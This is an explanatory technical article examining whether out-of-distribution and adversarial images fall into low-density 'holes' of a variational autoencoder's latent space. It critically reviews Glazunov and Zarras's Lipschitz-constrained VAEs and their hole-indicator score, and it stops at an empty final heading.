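# Do adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs gather in low-density regions of a variational autoencoder's latent space?

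## What is a VAE's latent space, and what makes a region of it low-density?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to compress data, most often images, into short lists of numbers and to rebuild the data from those lists. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). The list for one image is its code, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. A latent space may have ten dimensions where the images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so it is a natural place to look for structure that is hard to see in the images.

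That structure could help detect problem inputs to a deployed image classifier, which will meet pictures unlike any in its training data and perhaps some altered to fool it. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, argue that a VAE tends to place unfamiliar pictures in parts of the latent space that the training data left vacant. Glazunov (2025) extends the claim to altered pictures in his TU Delft dissertation, *Towards Robust Deep Learning*. If they are right, a code in a nearly empty region is a sign that its picture may be unfamiliar or altered. But this literature uses "empty" in more than one sense, and a region that is empty in one sense can be crowded in another.

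### Encoder, decoder and training objective

A VAE models images as generated in two steps. First, a code z is drawn at random from the prior p(z), a distribution that the designer fixes before training. The prior is usually a standard normal, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then a neural network called the decoder maps z to a distribution p(x|z) over images x. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

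Going from an image x back to a code z requires the posterior p(z|x), which describes the codes that could have produced the image. With a neural decoder, the posterior can't be computed exactly because that would require an integral over the whole latent space. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies an approximation q(z|x), normally a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation in each dimension. The networks that Glazunov and Zarras used for small greyscale images take in 784 pixels and output ten means and ten standard deviations. An image therefore occupies a small cloud in latent space rather than a point, although plots often show only the cloud's centre.

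Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-density that the model assigns to each training image. That quantity involves the same impossible integral. Training therefore maximises a substitute, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)], with z drawn from q(z|x)

The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), so maximising it over the training set approximately maximises the likelihood of the data (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019, *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

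The first term measures reconstruction. The model draws a code from the image's cloud, decodes it, and computes the log probability of the original image under the result. If the decoder gives a pixel a 90% chance of being white and the pixel is white, that pixel contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the pixel is black, it contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. The sum over pixels is high only when the code retains enough information to rebuild the image.

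The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares the image's cloud with the prior. For a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each dimension adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1. At that point the cloud is identical to the prior and the code holds no information about the image at all. The two terms therefore conflict. Reconstruction is easiest when different images have narrow clouds that stand well apart, whereas the KL term is smallest when every cloud coincides with the prior. Where the training images end up in latent space is a compromise between the two.

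### The aggregated posterior

To see where the training images did end up, average their clouds. For training images x₁ to x_N, the aggregated posterior is

q(z) = (1/N) [q(z|x₁) + q(z|x₂) + … + q(z|x_N)]

q(z) is the distribution of codes produced by picking a training image at random and drawing a code from its cloud. Its density is high where many clouds overlap and close to zero where none reach. Here, "latent density" means the value of q(z) at a code unless the prior is named.

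The prior and the aggregated posterior are easy to confuse because both are distributions over the latent space. The prior is an assumption that training doesn't change, whereas the aggregated posterior depends on the data, the networks and the length of training. Computing the prior at a code takes one line of arithmetic, but computing the aggregated posterior exactly involves every training image. Glazunov and Zarras give the amount of computation as one reason for devising a score that doesn't require the aggregated posterior.

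### What "empty" can mean

In the simplest sense, a region of latent space is empty if it has low density under the prior. For a standard normal prior, density depends only on distance from the origin and decreases with that distance, regardless of the training images.

A density hole, by contrast, is a region where the prior is high but the aggregated posterior is low. Under the prior, codes would be expected there, but the training data produced hardly any. Glazunov and Zarras credit Xu and colleagues, who worked on text, with discovering such regions.

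A continuity hole is a region of latent space where two nearby codes decode to very different outputs. This definition depends on the decoder and does not involve density. Glazunov and Zarras take it from Falorsi and colleagues, who looked for such regions by comparing distances between pairs of points in latent space with distances between the corresponding images.

The prior and the aggregated posterior can differ greatly, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a VAE has a single latent dimension and a standard normal prior, and its training images are split equally between two groups, say handwritten zeros and ones. The encoder maps every zero to a distribution centred at −0.95 and every one to a distribution centred at +0.95, both with standard deviation 0.3. The aggregated posterior then has two peaks with a valley between them.

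| Code z | Prior density | Latent density | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.009 | midway between the clusters |
| 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.665 | centre of one cluster |
| 3 | 0.004 | about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | far outside both |

Between the clusters, the latent density is lowest at z = 0, where the prior density is highest. Ranking codes by prior density would therefore make z = 0 the most typical code, even though the latent density there is about 75 times lower than at the centre of a cluster. The interval from −0.35 to 0.35 holds 27% of the prior's probability but about 2% of the aggregated posterior's. At z = 3, both densities are low, so the code is remote but not in a density hole.

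Simple summary statistics would miss the problem. The two-humped distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.99, almost exactly the prior's values.

Why would training leave a gap at the prior's peak, when the KL term is there to hold codes close to the prior? The KL term applies to each image's cloud separately. Averaged over the training set, it splits exactly into two parts:

average of KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] = I(x; z) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

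The first part, the mutual information I(x; z), measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The second is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. In the example, the KL term averages 1.20 nats (units of information with natural logarithms). About 0.69 of that, which is ln 2, is information about whether the image is a zero or a one, and the remaining 0.51 is mismatch. Sliding both clusters to the origin would reduce the KL term by 0.45 nats per image, but the decoder could then not distinguish a zero from a one. For images of hundreds of pixels, the reconstruction loss would rise by far more than 0.45 nats, so the gap between the clusters remains.

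Whether z = 0 is also a continuity hole depends on the decoder. It is one if the decoder's output flips from a clear zero to a clear one within a tiny interval around the origin. If the output changes at a constant rate all along the line, the density hole remains but there is no continuity hole anywhere. Glazunov and Zarras cite work by Li and colleagues for the claim that a hole detected by the density-based score will also be detected by the distance-based one. Even if this is true, the converse does not follow, because a decoder's output can also change abruptly in the middle of a crowded region, for instance along the border between two clusters that touch.

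This matters for interpreting the experiments because the formula for Glazunov and Zarras's proposed score, the hole indicator, does not include latent density. The score is the standard deviation of log p(x|z) over codes z sampled from q(z|x), so it measures how much the decoder's log-likelihood for an image varies across the codes sampled for that image.

### Distance from the origin in many dimensions

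Real latent spaces have more than one dimension, which also changes where codes from a standard normal prior fall. On a line, the codes cluster around the middle, but in ten dimensions hardly any are there.

Samples from a standard normal prior in many dimensions concentrate in a thin shell away from the origin because there is more space farther out. In m dimensions, the amount of space at distance r from the origin grows as r to the power m − 1, while the prior density falls as exp(−r²/2). The number of codes at distance r is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at r = √(m − 1). Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use this radius as the place where most of the prior's mass lies. Glazunov and Zarras use √m, the root-mean-square distance. The difference is negligible at the latent sizes in their experiments (3.0 against 3.2 for m = 10, and 8.3 against 8.4 for m = 70). The thickness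 of the shell barely changes with m, and the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.7. This shell is called the typical set, the region in which nearly all samples fall.

With m = 10, the prior density at the origin is about 148 times the density at radius √10, but only about one sample in 5,800 from the prior lands within distance 1 of the origin. An image's code at the origin would therefore be in a very unusual location, even though it would have the highest possible prior density.

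Latent density partly shares this problem. If a VAE's aggregated posterior exactly matched the prior, its latent density would be highest at the origin. Yet training codes would almost never fall there, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is very little volume near the origin. A code can therefore be unusual without being in a low-density region, so a test for low density detects only one kind of unusual location.

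### Problematic inputs, and how experiments score them

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source other than the one that supplied the training data, whether or not it looks strange. Glazunov gives the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories that don't include "measuring tape". Shown a measuring tape, the classifier labels it a chainsaw with a probability of at least 90%. When two sources overlap, the same picture could have come from either, so inspecting it can't settle whether it is out-of-distribution.

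An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. Glazunov's example is an altered photograph of a cat that still looks like a cat to a person, but the same classifier labels it a peacock, again with at least 90% probability. Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs together are "problematic inputs", and unaltered inputs from the training distribution are "inliers".

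Most of the relevant experiments use four public collections of small images:

- MNIST: greyscale scans of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of house-number digits, also 32 by 32 pixels.

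In a typical experiment, researchers train a VAE on one image dataset, then mix held-out images from that dataset with images from another. A method may work well when MNIST is the training set and Fashion-MNIST is the out-of-distribution set, but fail when the two are swapped.

Each method gives every image a score, and a higher score is meant to indicate a problematic input. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic input scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier. Perfect separation gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the score tends to rank inliers above problematic inputs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained VAEs on Fashion-MNIST and tried to detect MNIST digits by their low likelihood under the model. The ROC AUC was 55.7%, barely better than guessing. Results like this are much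 of the reason for looking at the latent space instead.

FPR80 is the share of inliers that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 80% of the problematic inputs, which is closer to what an operator would notice. A lower FPR80 is better, and an uninformative score has an FPR80 of 80%. Both measures describe how well a score separates two groups of images, but not where the images lie in latent space.

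### The hypothesis

Glazunov writes that both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs "tend to gravitate to latent holes", which he describes as low-density regions of the aggregated posterior. This claim is hard to refute as worded, because "tend" sets no threshold and "holes" could refer to density or to continuity. A testable version must specify which density is meant, which group the inputs are compared with, and how large the effect should be.

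To test the hypothesis, we need a VAE trained on one dataset, problematic inputs from a stated source, and inliers not used in training. We draw a code from q(z|x) for every image in both groups and compute the latent density q(z) at each code. The hypothesis is that more than half of the problematic inputs have codes below the density that 95% of the inlier codes exceed. If the encoder did not distinguish the two groups, the share would be 5%. The 95% and one-half thresholds are conventions, and a result of 40% would still be interesting, but without some thresholds no result could count against the claim.

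The inliers have to be images the VAE was not trained on. q(z) is the average of the encoder's distributions for the training images, so each training image raises the density at its own code. Almost any new image would therefore look isolated compared with the training images.

A stronger hypothesis, suggested by the word "hole", adds that the low-density codes lie where the prior would lead us to expect codes, about as far from the origin as samples from the prior, rather than in the tails. If an encoder sent every unfamiliar image far from the origin, the weaker hypothesis would be confirmed and the stronger one refuted. If a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST placed MNIST digits where the training codes are as dense as they are around new images of clothing, both hypotheses would be false for that pair of datasets, no matter how well some other score separated the digits from the clothing.

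## Why would an encoder send unfamiliar inputs to sparse regions, and does anything force it to?

A VAE's encoder produces a code for any image of the right size, no matter how different it is from the training images. Glazunov and Zarras argue that a suitably constrained encoder must map unfamiliar images to the holes between the training codes. They prove that the constraint confines the codes, but they rely on an intuition about free space to conclude that unfamiliar images land in the holes.

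### The squeezing argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the set of possible images is bounded.
2. The encoder is continuous, so its outputs also form a bounded set.
3. A designer can make that set small enough to match the space that the training images use.
4. The training images already occupy the crowded parts of that space, so the only free room is in the holes.
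5. Unfamiliar images therefore tend to land in the holes.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any VAE built from standard layers. The set of possible images is compact, which in ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its edges. A continuous function maps a compact set to a compact set, so the encoder's outputs are bounded too. Boundedness of the inputs alone would not guarantee this, since 1/x is continuous for x between 0 and 1, excluding 0, but grows without limit as x approaches 0. However, this result doesn't determine how large the set of outputs is. It could extend ten standard deviations from the origin, leaving plenty of room for unfamiliar images far from the training codes.

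For step 3, Glazunov and Zarras therefore limit how strongly the encoder can respond to a change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant M if M is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If no two inputs are more than R apart, then for any images x and y:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖ ≤ MR

Here f(x) is the mean of the image's cloud, so no two means can be more than MR apart. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1 at any pixel, so R = 1 and the bound is M. With M = 5, each coordinate of the mean can vary by at most 5 across all possible images, including random noise.

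Glazunov and Zarras set M from the number of latent dimensions m:

M = √m + 2, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here √m is the radius of the prior's typical set, and the extra 2 allows for two standard deviations beyond that. The rule gives M = 5 for the ten-dimensional models and M = 10 for the 70-dimensional model of CIFAR-10.

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so Glazunov and Zarras enforce the limit by giving each of K layers the constant M^(1/K), which is 1.71 for three layers and M = 5. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the method shrinks the unit's weights so that their absolute values sum to no more than 1. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the sum can't change by more than 0.1 either. The layer then multiplies the result by M^(1/K) and applies GroupSort, an activation function that sorts values within groups and can't increase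 the largest change. Glazunov and Zarras avoid ReLU, the usual activation function, because Huster and colleagues proved that ReLU networks under this kind of weight limit can't approximate even the absolute value function.

However, the rule for M mixes two kinds of distance. √m is a straight-line distance, but the bound applies to each coordinate separately, so it confines the means to a cube rather than a ball. In high dimensions, most of a cube's volume is far from its centre. A random point in a 70-dimensional cube of side 10 is about 24 from the centre, while samples from the prior lie about 8.4 from the origin. The CIFAR-10 setting therefore leaves a lot of room outside the region that the prior favours, and the theorem doesn't guarantee step 3. In ten dimensions with a cube of side 5, the distances are 4.6 and 3.2, a much closer match. Glazunov and Zarras also trained encoders with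 M = 1, which is a much tighter bound.

They also tried limiting the space another way, by replacing the flat latent space with the surface of a sphere and using a uniform prior. The prior density is then the same everywhere, so there are no tails and any sparse region is a density hole. They used this version only in very low dimensions. The surface area of a sphere of radius 1 peaks at about seven dimensions and shrinks to almost nothing beyond twenty, so they considered it unusable for larger latent spaces.

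### Does a bounded space leave only the holes?

Any number of images can share one code, so a region of latent space can't fill up, and Step 4 wrongly assumes that crowded regions are full. An encoder can give a handbag and a handwritten 7 the same mean, and no theorem about bounded sets rules this out.

The encoder must give identical clouds to some different images. With ten latent dimensions, it turns 784 pixel values into 20 numbers, and no continuous function can do that without repeating some outputs. The encoder learns to keep the details that help reconstruct the training images and discard others. If an unfamiliar image differs from a training image only in discarded details, the two will have the same cloud.

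The training objective doesn't force an encoder to send unfamiliar images to sparse regions. The ELBO is averaged over training images and contains no term for any other image. If we altered an encoder so that every unfamiliar image moved from a sparse region to the middle of a cluster, while the training images kept their codes, the training loss would not change. Researchers can push unfamiliar images toward sparse regions by training on examples of outliers, but Glazunov and Zarras choose not to because suitable examples aren't always available.

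Continuity does little to constrain where an unfamiliar input is encoded either. The Lipschitz bound keeps an image's code near a training image's code only if the two images are close at every pixel. A shoe and a digit usually differ by nearly 1 at some pixel, where one is bright and the other black. For a difference that large, the bound allows the code to be almost anywhere in the cube.

A better argument relies on volume. Suppose the codes of unfamiliar images were spread evenly over the available space. In the earlier one-dimensional example of zeros and ones, if the space runs from −2 to 2, the densest region containing 95% of the training codes takes up 59% of it, so 41% of the unfamiliar codes would land in sparse regions. With ten independent dimensions of this kind, the equivalent region would take up at most 3% of the space, so at least 97% of unfamiliar codes would land in sparse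 regions, far above the one-half threshold for the hypothesis.

This argument doesn't depend on squeezing, since a larger space would be even emptier. Squeezing would only remove the distant tails from the sparse regions that the codes can reach. The argument's weak point is its assumption of an even spread. An encoder applies features learned from the training images, so a new picture with a familiar combination of strokes and edges can easily land among the training codes. Squeezing the codes into less room could also make them overlap more.

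Glazunov and Zarras accept that familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap in an ordinary VAE, and they call the placement of outliers "basically arbitrary". They base their claim that squeezing sends outliers to the holes on their experiments, not on the theorem.

### Does a normal prior contradict the theory of neural networks?

Glazunov and Zarras also present compactness as the remedy for "a significant theoretical flaw" in the standard VAE. They argue that the flaw follows from the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact set if its activation function isn't a polynomial. They reason that an encoder with compact inputs must have compact outputs. Because a standard normal prior has positive density at every distance from the origin, they conclude that it contradicts the theorem.

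The encoder's outputs can lie in a compact set even though the prior has positive density everywhere, because those outputs are means and standard deviations. The codes are samples from q(z|x), a normal distribution that also has positive density everywhere. In the one-dimensional example, the encoder uses only two means, but the latent density at z = 3 is still above zero. The universal approximation theorem concerns the functions a network can approximate and places no condition on the prior.

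If the encoder's means are bounded and each input's posterior is narrower than the prior, the aggregated posterior must fall off faster than the prior far from the origin, so the two can't match exactly. This mismatch matters very little in practice because prior samples rarely fall that far out. In ten dimensions, only about one in 175,000 has any coordinate above 5 or below -5.

Glazunov and Zarras add that their constraint gives the decoder a compact set of inputs during training. This is true for the sphere, where every code lies on the surface. In the flat space, the decoder still receives samples from normal distributions, which are unbounded even when their means are bounded. The detection method can work without any of this, but the supposed flaw does not justify constraining the latent space.

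### Latent density depends on the coordinates

Density itself can be an unreliable measure of how unusual an input is. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved that even a model that has learned the density of its training data without error can rank an anomaly as more typical than an ordinary input, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data.

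Suppose an invertible function f relabels each value x as y = f(x). In one dimension, the change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers the density of the points in it and compressing it raises the density, whatever the points represent. For example, let x be a quantity between 0 and 1, with 90% of the data spread evenly over the lower half and 10% over the upper half.

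| Coordinates | Density at the point x = 0.25 | Density at the point x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Lower half stretched by 1.8, upper half compressed to a fifth | 1 | 1 |
| Lower half stretched by 9, upper half compressed to a tenth | 0.2 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same data. The relabelling is reversible, and 90% of the data still come from the original lower half. But the point at 0.75 goes from being one-ninth as dense as the point at 0.25 to being ten times as dense.

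Le Lan and Dinh show that this works in any number of dimensions. Given a distribution with positive density everywhere, a designer can choose any positive score for each point, subject to mild conditions, and find an invertible relabelling that turns those scores into densities by changing only one coordinate. Their example is a nearly black picture that contains a few white pixels. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer than near-black ones, but they occupy a thousandth of the volume in colour space, so the two have the same density. A density test flags one particular shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels.

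Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a VAE's fixed prior doesn't force unfamiliar inputs into sparse regions. For any inlier and outlier, some continuous, invertible relabelling swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Their construction first transforms the distribution into a uniform one. It then rotates a small region so that the two points change places, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge, and reverses the first transformation.

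In a VAE, we can apply such a relabelling after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the KL term, because the relabelling preserves the prior. The ELBO is therefore the same for both arrangements. Real VAEs have less freedom than this, because the encoder's distribution for each input must remain normal with independent coordinates, and most relabellings would change that.

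Whether an image has low latent density therefore depends on the encoder and the coordinate system as well as the image. Glazunov and Zarras cite Le Lan and Dinh to explain why the density a generative model assigns to an image is an unreliable sign of an outlier. The same objection applies to the aggregated posterior, which is also a density in learned coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that misleading coordinates exist, but not that training tends to produce them, so latent density could still work well in practice, though without a guarantee. They also assume that the training distribution gives positive density to every possible input. If some kind of image had zero density, no invertible relabelling could make it look typical. They defend the assumption by noting that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere.

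A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because stretching the space changes both densities by the same factor. In the one-dimensional example, the aggregated posterior divided by the prior is 2.6 at the centre of a cluster, 0.02 midway between the clusters and about 10⁻⁸ at z = 3. A low ratio identifies empty regions in any coordinates, but it doesn't distinguish density holes from tails. The result also depends on the choice of denominator, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

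### How far can an attack move a code?

The Lipschitz bound is more informative about adversarial inputs than about out-of-distribution ones, because an attacker usually starts with an ordinary image and changes it slightly. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no coordinate of the mean can move by more than Mε. The mean itself can move a straight-line distance of up to √m·Mε, if every coordinate moves by the full amount.

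| Largest change per pixel | Model | Most that one coordinate can move | Most that the mean can move in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | M = 5, m = 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | M = 5, m = 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | M = 10, m = 70 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | M = 10, m = 70 | 3 | 25.1 |

For comparison, two random samples from the prior are typically about 4.5 apart in ten dimensions and 11.8 apart in 70. In the smaller model, a perturbation of 0.1 therefore can't move a code very far, but one of 0.3 could move it as far away as the code of an unrelated image.

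In the one-dimensional example, the dense region around the cluster at 0.95 extends down to about 0.36. A weak attack with a maximum shift of 0.5 can move a code from 0.95 only as far as 0.45, which is still among the training codes. The same attack could move a code from 0.6, near the edge of the cluster, to 0.1, inside the hole. A stronger attack with a maximum shift of 1.5 could move a code from 0.95 across the hole to −0.55, in the other cluster, and an attacker who wants a one to pass for a zero has good reason to do this. The bound therefore makes it harder for weak attacks to reach a hole, but it doesn't make strong attacks stop there.

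Small shifts can add up across several dimensions. With ten dimensions like the one in the example, a sphere of radius 1.3 around a cluster's centre contains 95% of that cluster's codes, and a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate would move a code from the centre to a point outside it. But a single pattern of pixel changes would have to push all ten outputs to their limits at once. If an output depended equally on all 784 pixels, random changes of ±0.1 would typically move it by only about 0.02. An attack designed to fool a separate classifier may also move the code much less than the bound allows, because it isn't aimed at the encoder.

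Glazunov argues for constraining the encoder partly because doing so limits attackers. He also reports that attacks too slight for a person to notice tend to leave the code close to its original position. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that adversarial inputs tend to fall in low-density regions, unless those regions lie very close to the codes of ordinary images.

The bound does not restrict where the code can move when an attack changes a few pixels completely. Glazunov's tests include one such attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which finds the pixels that most influence a classifier and alters them by up to the full range. Turning even one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in the maximum norm, so the bound rises to M and allows the code to move anywhere in the cube.

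An attack can also change the width of an image's cloud. If the Lipschitz limit covers the encoder's outputs for log σ as well as the means, then with M = 5 a perturbation of 0.1 can multiply each standard deviation by up to e^0.5, or about 1.65. A wider cloud usually raises the hole indicator, so an attack can raise it without moving the cloud's centre.

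## What did the latent-hole experiments find?

Glazunov and Zarras trained VAEs with constrained latent spaces and separated out-of-distribution images from inliers very well, even on two pairs of datasets where plain likelihood performs poorly. From this, they conclude that anomalous inputs "predominantly tend to land on the vacant latent holes". However, only one of their detection experiments includes a picture of where the codes lie relative to a hole. The others rely on the hole indicator, a score computed from the decoder's output.

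### How the hole indicator works

Scoring an image x takes four steps:

1. Encode x to get the mean and standard deviation of its cloud, q(z|x).
2. Draw N codes from the cloud.
3. Decode each code and compute log p(x|z), the log-likelihood of the original image under the result.
4. Take the standard deviation of the N log-likelihoods.

If L̄ is the average of the N log-likelihoods, the formula is:

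hole indicator(x) = √[ Σ (log p(x|zᵢ) − L̄)² / (N − 1) ]

The codes in one cloud are close together, so they normally decode to similar pictures. The original image is then about equally likely under all of them, and the score is low. If the cloud lies across a continuity hole, the decoded pictures differ sharply, so the image's log-likelihoods can differ too.

The hole indicator takes little compute because it needs only the image under test and N passes through the decoder. Glazunov and Zarras say they draw "several" codes but don't give the number.

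They also tested a variant based on importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the likelihood p(x). It draws codes from the image's cloud and averages these weights:

w(z) = p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x)

The variant is the standard deviation of log w(z), so anyone who already estimates p(x) this way can get the score with almost no extra computation. Glazunov and Zarras justify it with an identity that splits the variance of a pixel into the variance around each decoded picture and the variance between decoded pictures. The identity makes the score plausible, but the score doesn't follow from it, because the identity describes how a pixel varies across the images that the model generates, while the score measures how the likelihood of one fixed image varies across codes.

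Unlike the hole indicator, the variant includes the prior density p(z), but this makes little difference for images. If a ten-dimensional cloud has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in every dimension, log p(z) varies by about 1 nat from code to code, and log q(z|x) by about 2.2. The decoder's log-likelihood, log p(x|z), is a sum over hundreds of pixels and can easily vary by tens of nats, so both scores mostly measure its variation.

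### Two digits on a sphere

In one experiment, Glazunov and Zarras trained a VAE on only the zeros and ones in MNIST. Its latent space was the surface of an ordinary sphere, with a uniform prior. The zeros and ones formed two clusters with a gap between them. When they encoded the nines, which the model had never seen, the codes landed densely in the gap.

With a uniform prior, this gap is a density hole, so the plot is the paper's most direct evidence that unfamiliar images land in such holes. But it includes only one of the eight held-out digits, and Glazunov and Zarras don't report what share of the nines fell in the gap. The nines' position also has a simpler explanation than a lack of free space elsewhere. A nine has a loop like a zero and a stroke like a one, so an encoder that has learned to tell loops from strokes might well place it between the two. That explanation gives no reason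 to expect an image of a handbag to land there.

They also measured how well the hole indicator detects outliers in spherical latent spaces. The last row of this table uses a sphere with one more dimension:

| Training images | Outliers | Likelihood, ordinary VAE | Likelihood, spherical VAE | Hole indicator, spherical VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | Other eight digits | 96.84 | 97.07 | 89.05 |
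| Zeros and ones | Fashion-MNIST | 99.85 | 99.85 | 94.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 45.13 | 45.25 | 87.37 |

*ROC AUC, in percent.*

The hole indicator succeeds on the pair where likelihood fails, but does worse than likelihood on the other two. At the threshold that catches 80% of the held-out digits, it wrongly flags 16.1% of the zeros and ones, while likelihood in the same spherical model wrongly flags 4.3%. The indicator should have done better if the held-out digits all fell in a clear gap and it reliably detected gaps, so either some digits landed elsewhere or some codes in the gap decode steadily.

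### Three pairs of datasets

For their main comparison, Glazunov and Zarras used flat latent spaces with a Lipschitz limit.

The table shows their results beside two from Glazunov's dissertation. Glazunov used Bayesian VAEs, which learn a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set. He drew 200 sets of weights, estimated each image's log-likelihood under every set, and took the standard deviation. He trained one model with Bayes by Backprop, which fits a normal distribution to each weight, and another with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which samples weights by simulating a noisy physical system.

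| Score | Model | MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Ordinary VAE | 99.99 | 54.03 | 61.08 |
| Hole indicator | Lipschitz VAE | 99.87 | 99.69 | 91.76 |
| Variation in log w(z) | Lipschitz VAE | 99.78 | 99.21 | 86.40 |
| Variation across weights | Bayes by Backprop | 99.99 | 99.64 | 89.98 |
| Variation across weights | SGHMC | 99.91 | 99.56 | 92.52 |

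*ROC AUC, in percent. The training dataset comes first in each pair.*

The hole indicator performs much better than likelihood. On CIFAR-10, when it catches 80% of the house numbers, it wrongly flags 12.3% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 56.25% for likelihood. Some other scores beat it on a single pair of datasets, but Glazunov and Zarras value it because it works on all three pairs. One such score, which corrects likelihood for how well an image compresses, reaches 95.87% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0% on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST.

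It's less clear that squeezing the latent space produced the improvement. The likelihood and hole-indicator rows differ in the score, the limit on the encoder, and the architecture. The ordinary VAEs use convolutional layers, while the Lipschitz VAEs use fully connected ones. Glazunov and Zarras didn't include the hole indicator for an ordinary VAE here, so the comparison can't separate the effect of squeezing from that of the score.

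The Bayesian results suggest that squeezing isn't necessary. Those models don't limit the encoder, yet SGHMC slightly outperforms the hole indicator on CIFAR-10. Glazunov and Zarras's table omits variation across weights but includes three other scores for the Bayes by Backprop model, the best of which reached only 84.76% on CIFAR-10.

Later in his dissertation, Glazunov reports that a single classical VAE, using importance sampling and no distribution over weights, gave results comparable to those of the Bayesian models. That would save a lot of computation, since his Bayesian models took 1,628 and 1,473 minutes to train and his ordinary VAE took 345. The result also weakens the case that a specially bounded latent space is responsible for good detection.

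Another weakness of the main comparison is that Glazunov and Zarras trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but not the reverse. Glazunov recommends testing both directions to detect scores that merely reflect how simple or complex an image is. He did this with the Bayesian models and got 93.29% and 94.70% when he trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

The paper is also inconsistent about which network received the Lipschitz constants of 5 and 10. The formula that produces these numbers limits the encoder, but in the description of the main experiment they apply to the decoder. The dissertation repeats this. "Decoder" is probably a slip, because the formula is based on where samples from the prior lie, and the encoder outputs positions in that space. The difference matters because a limit on the decoder directly affects the score. Glazunov and Zarras have published their code, which should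 settle the question.

### What makes the score rise?

Two images can have exactly the same cloud but very different hole indicators. For example, in a one-dimensional latent space, the decoder might give 50 pixels a 90% chance of being white and another 50 a 10% chance at the centre of the shared cloud. In image A, the first 50 pixels are white and the rest are black, so the reconstruction is good. In image B, all 100 are white, so half of the reconstruction is wrong.

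Suppose that moving the code by one standard deviation raises the log-odds of white, log[p/(1 − p)], by 0.5 at every pixel.

| Movement of the code | Change in log-likelihood of A | Change in log-likelihood of B |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation up | −1 | +24 |
| One standard deviation down | −1 | −26 |

*Approximate values, in nats.*

For image A, gains at some pixels nearly cancel losses at others, while for image B the errors all have the same sign. B's hole indicator is therefore about 25 and A's is below 2. Both images have the same codes, latent density and decoder, so the indicator can't depend on latent location alone.

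For a narrow cloud, the hole indicator is approximately

√[ Σⱼ (σⱼ gⱼ)² ], where gⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − pᵢ) × (change in the log-odds of pixel i per unit of zⱼ)

Here σⱼ is the cloud's width in dimension j, xᵢ is 1 if pixel i is white and 0 if it is black, and pᵢ is the decoder's probability that pixel i is white. The score depends on the width of the cloud, the steepness of the decoder and the errors in the reconstruction, but not directly on latent density.

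The formula also shows how the score could detect unfamiliar images even if the latent space had no holes. The encoder learns to put a training image's mean near a peak of log p(x|z), though the KL term also pulls on the mean. Near a peak, small changes in z have little effect on the log-likelihood. The encoder hasn't been trained to put an unfamiliar image's mean near a peak, so the log-likelihood can slope steeply there, even in a crowded region.

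Latent density could still influence the score indirectly. During training, the decoder rarely receives codes from sparse regions, so its output there is poorly constrained. That output may change abruptly or reconstruct the input badly, and either would raise the score. The hole indicator might then be a useful proxy for latent density, but someone would have to measure how closely the two are related.

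### Smoothing the decoder

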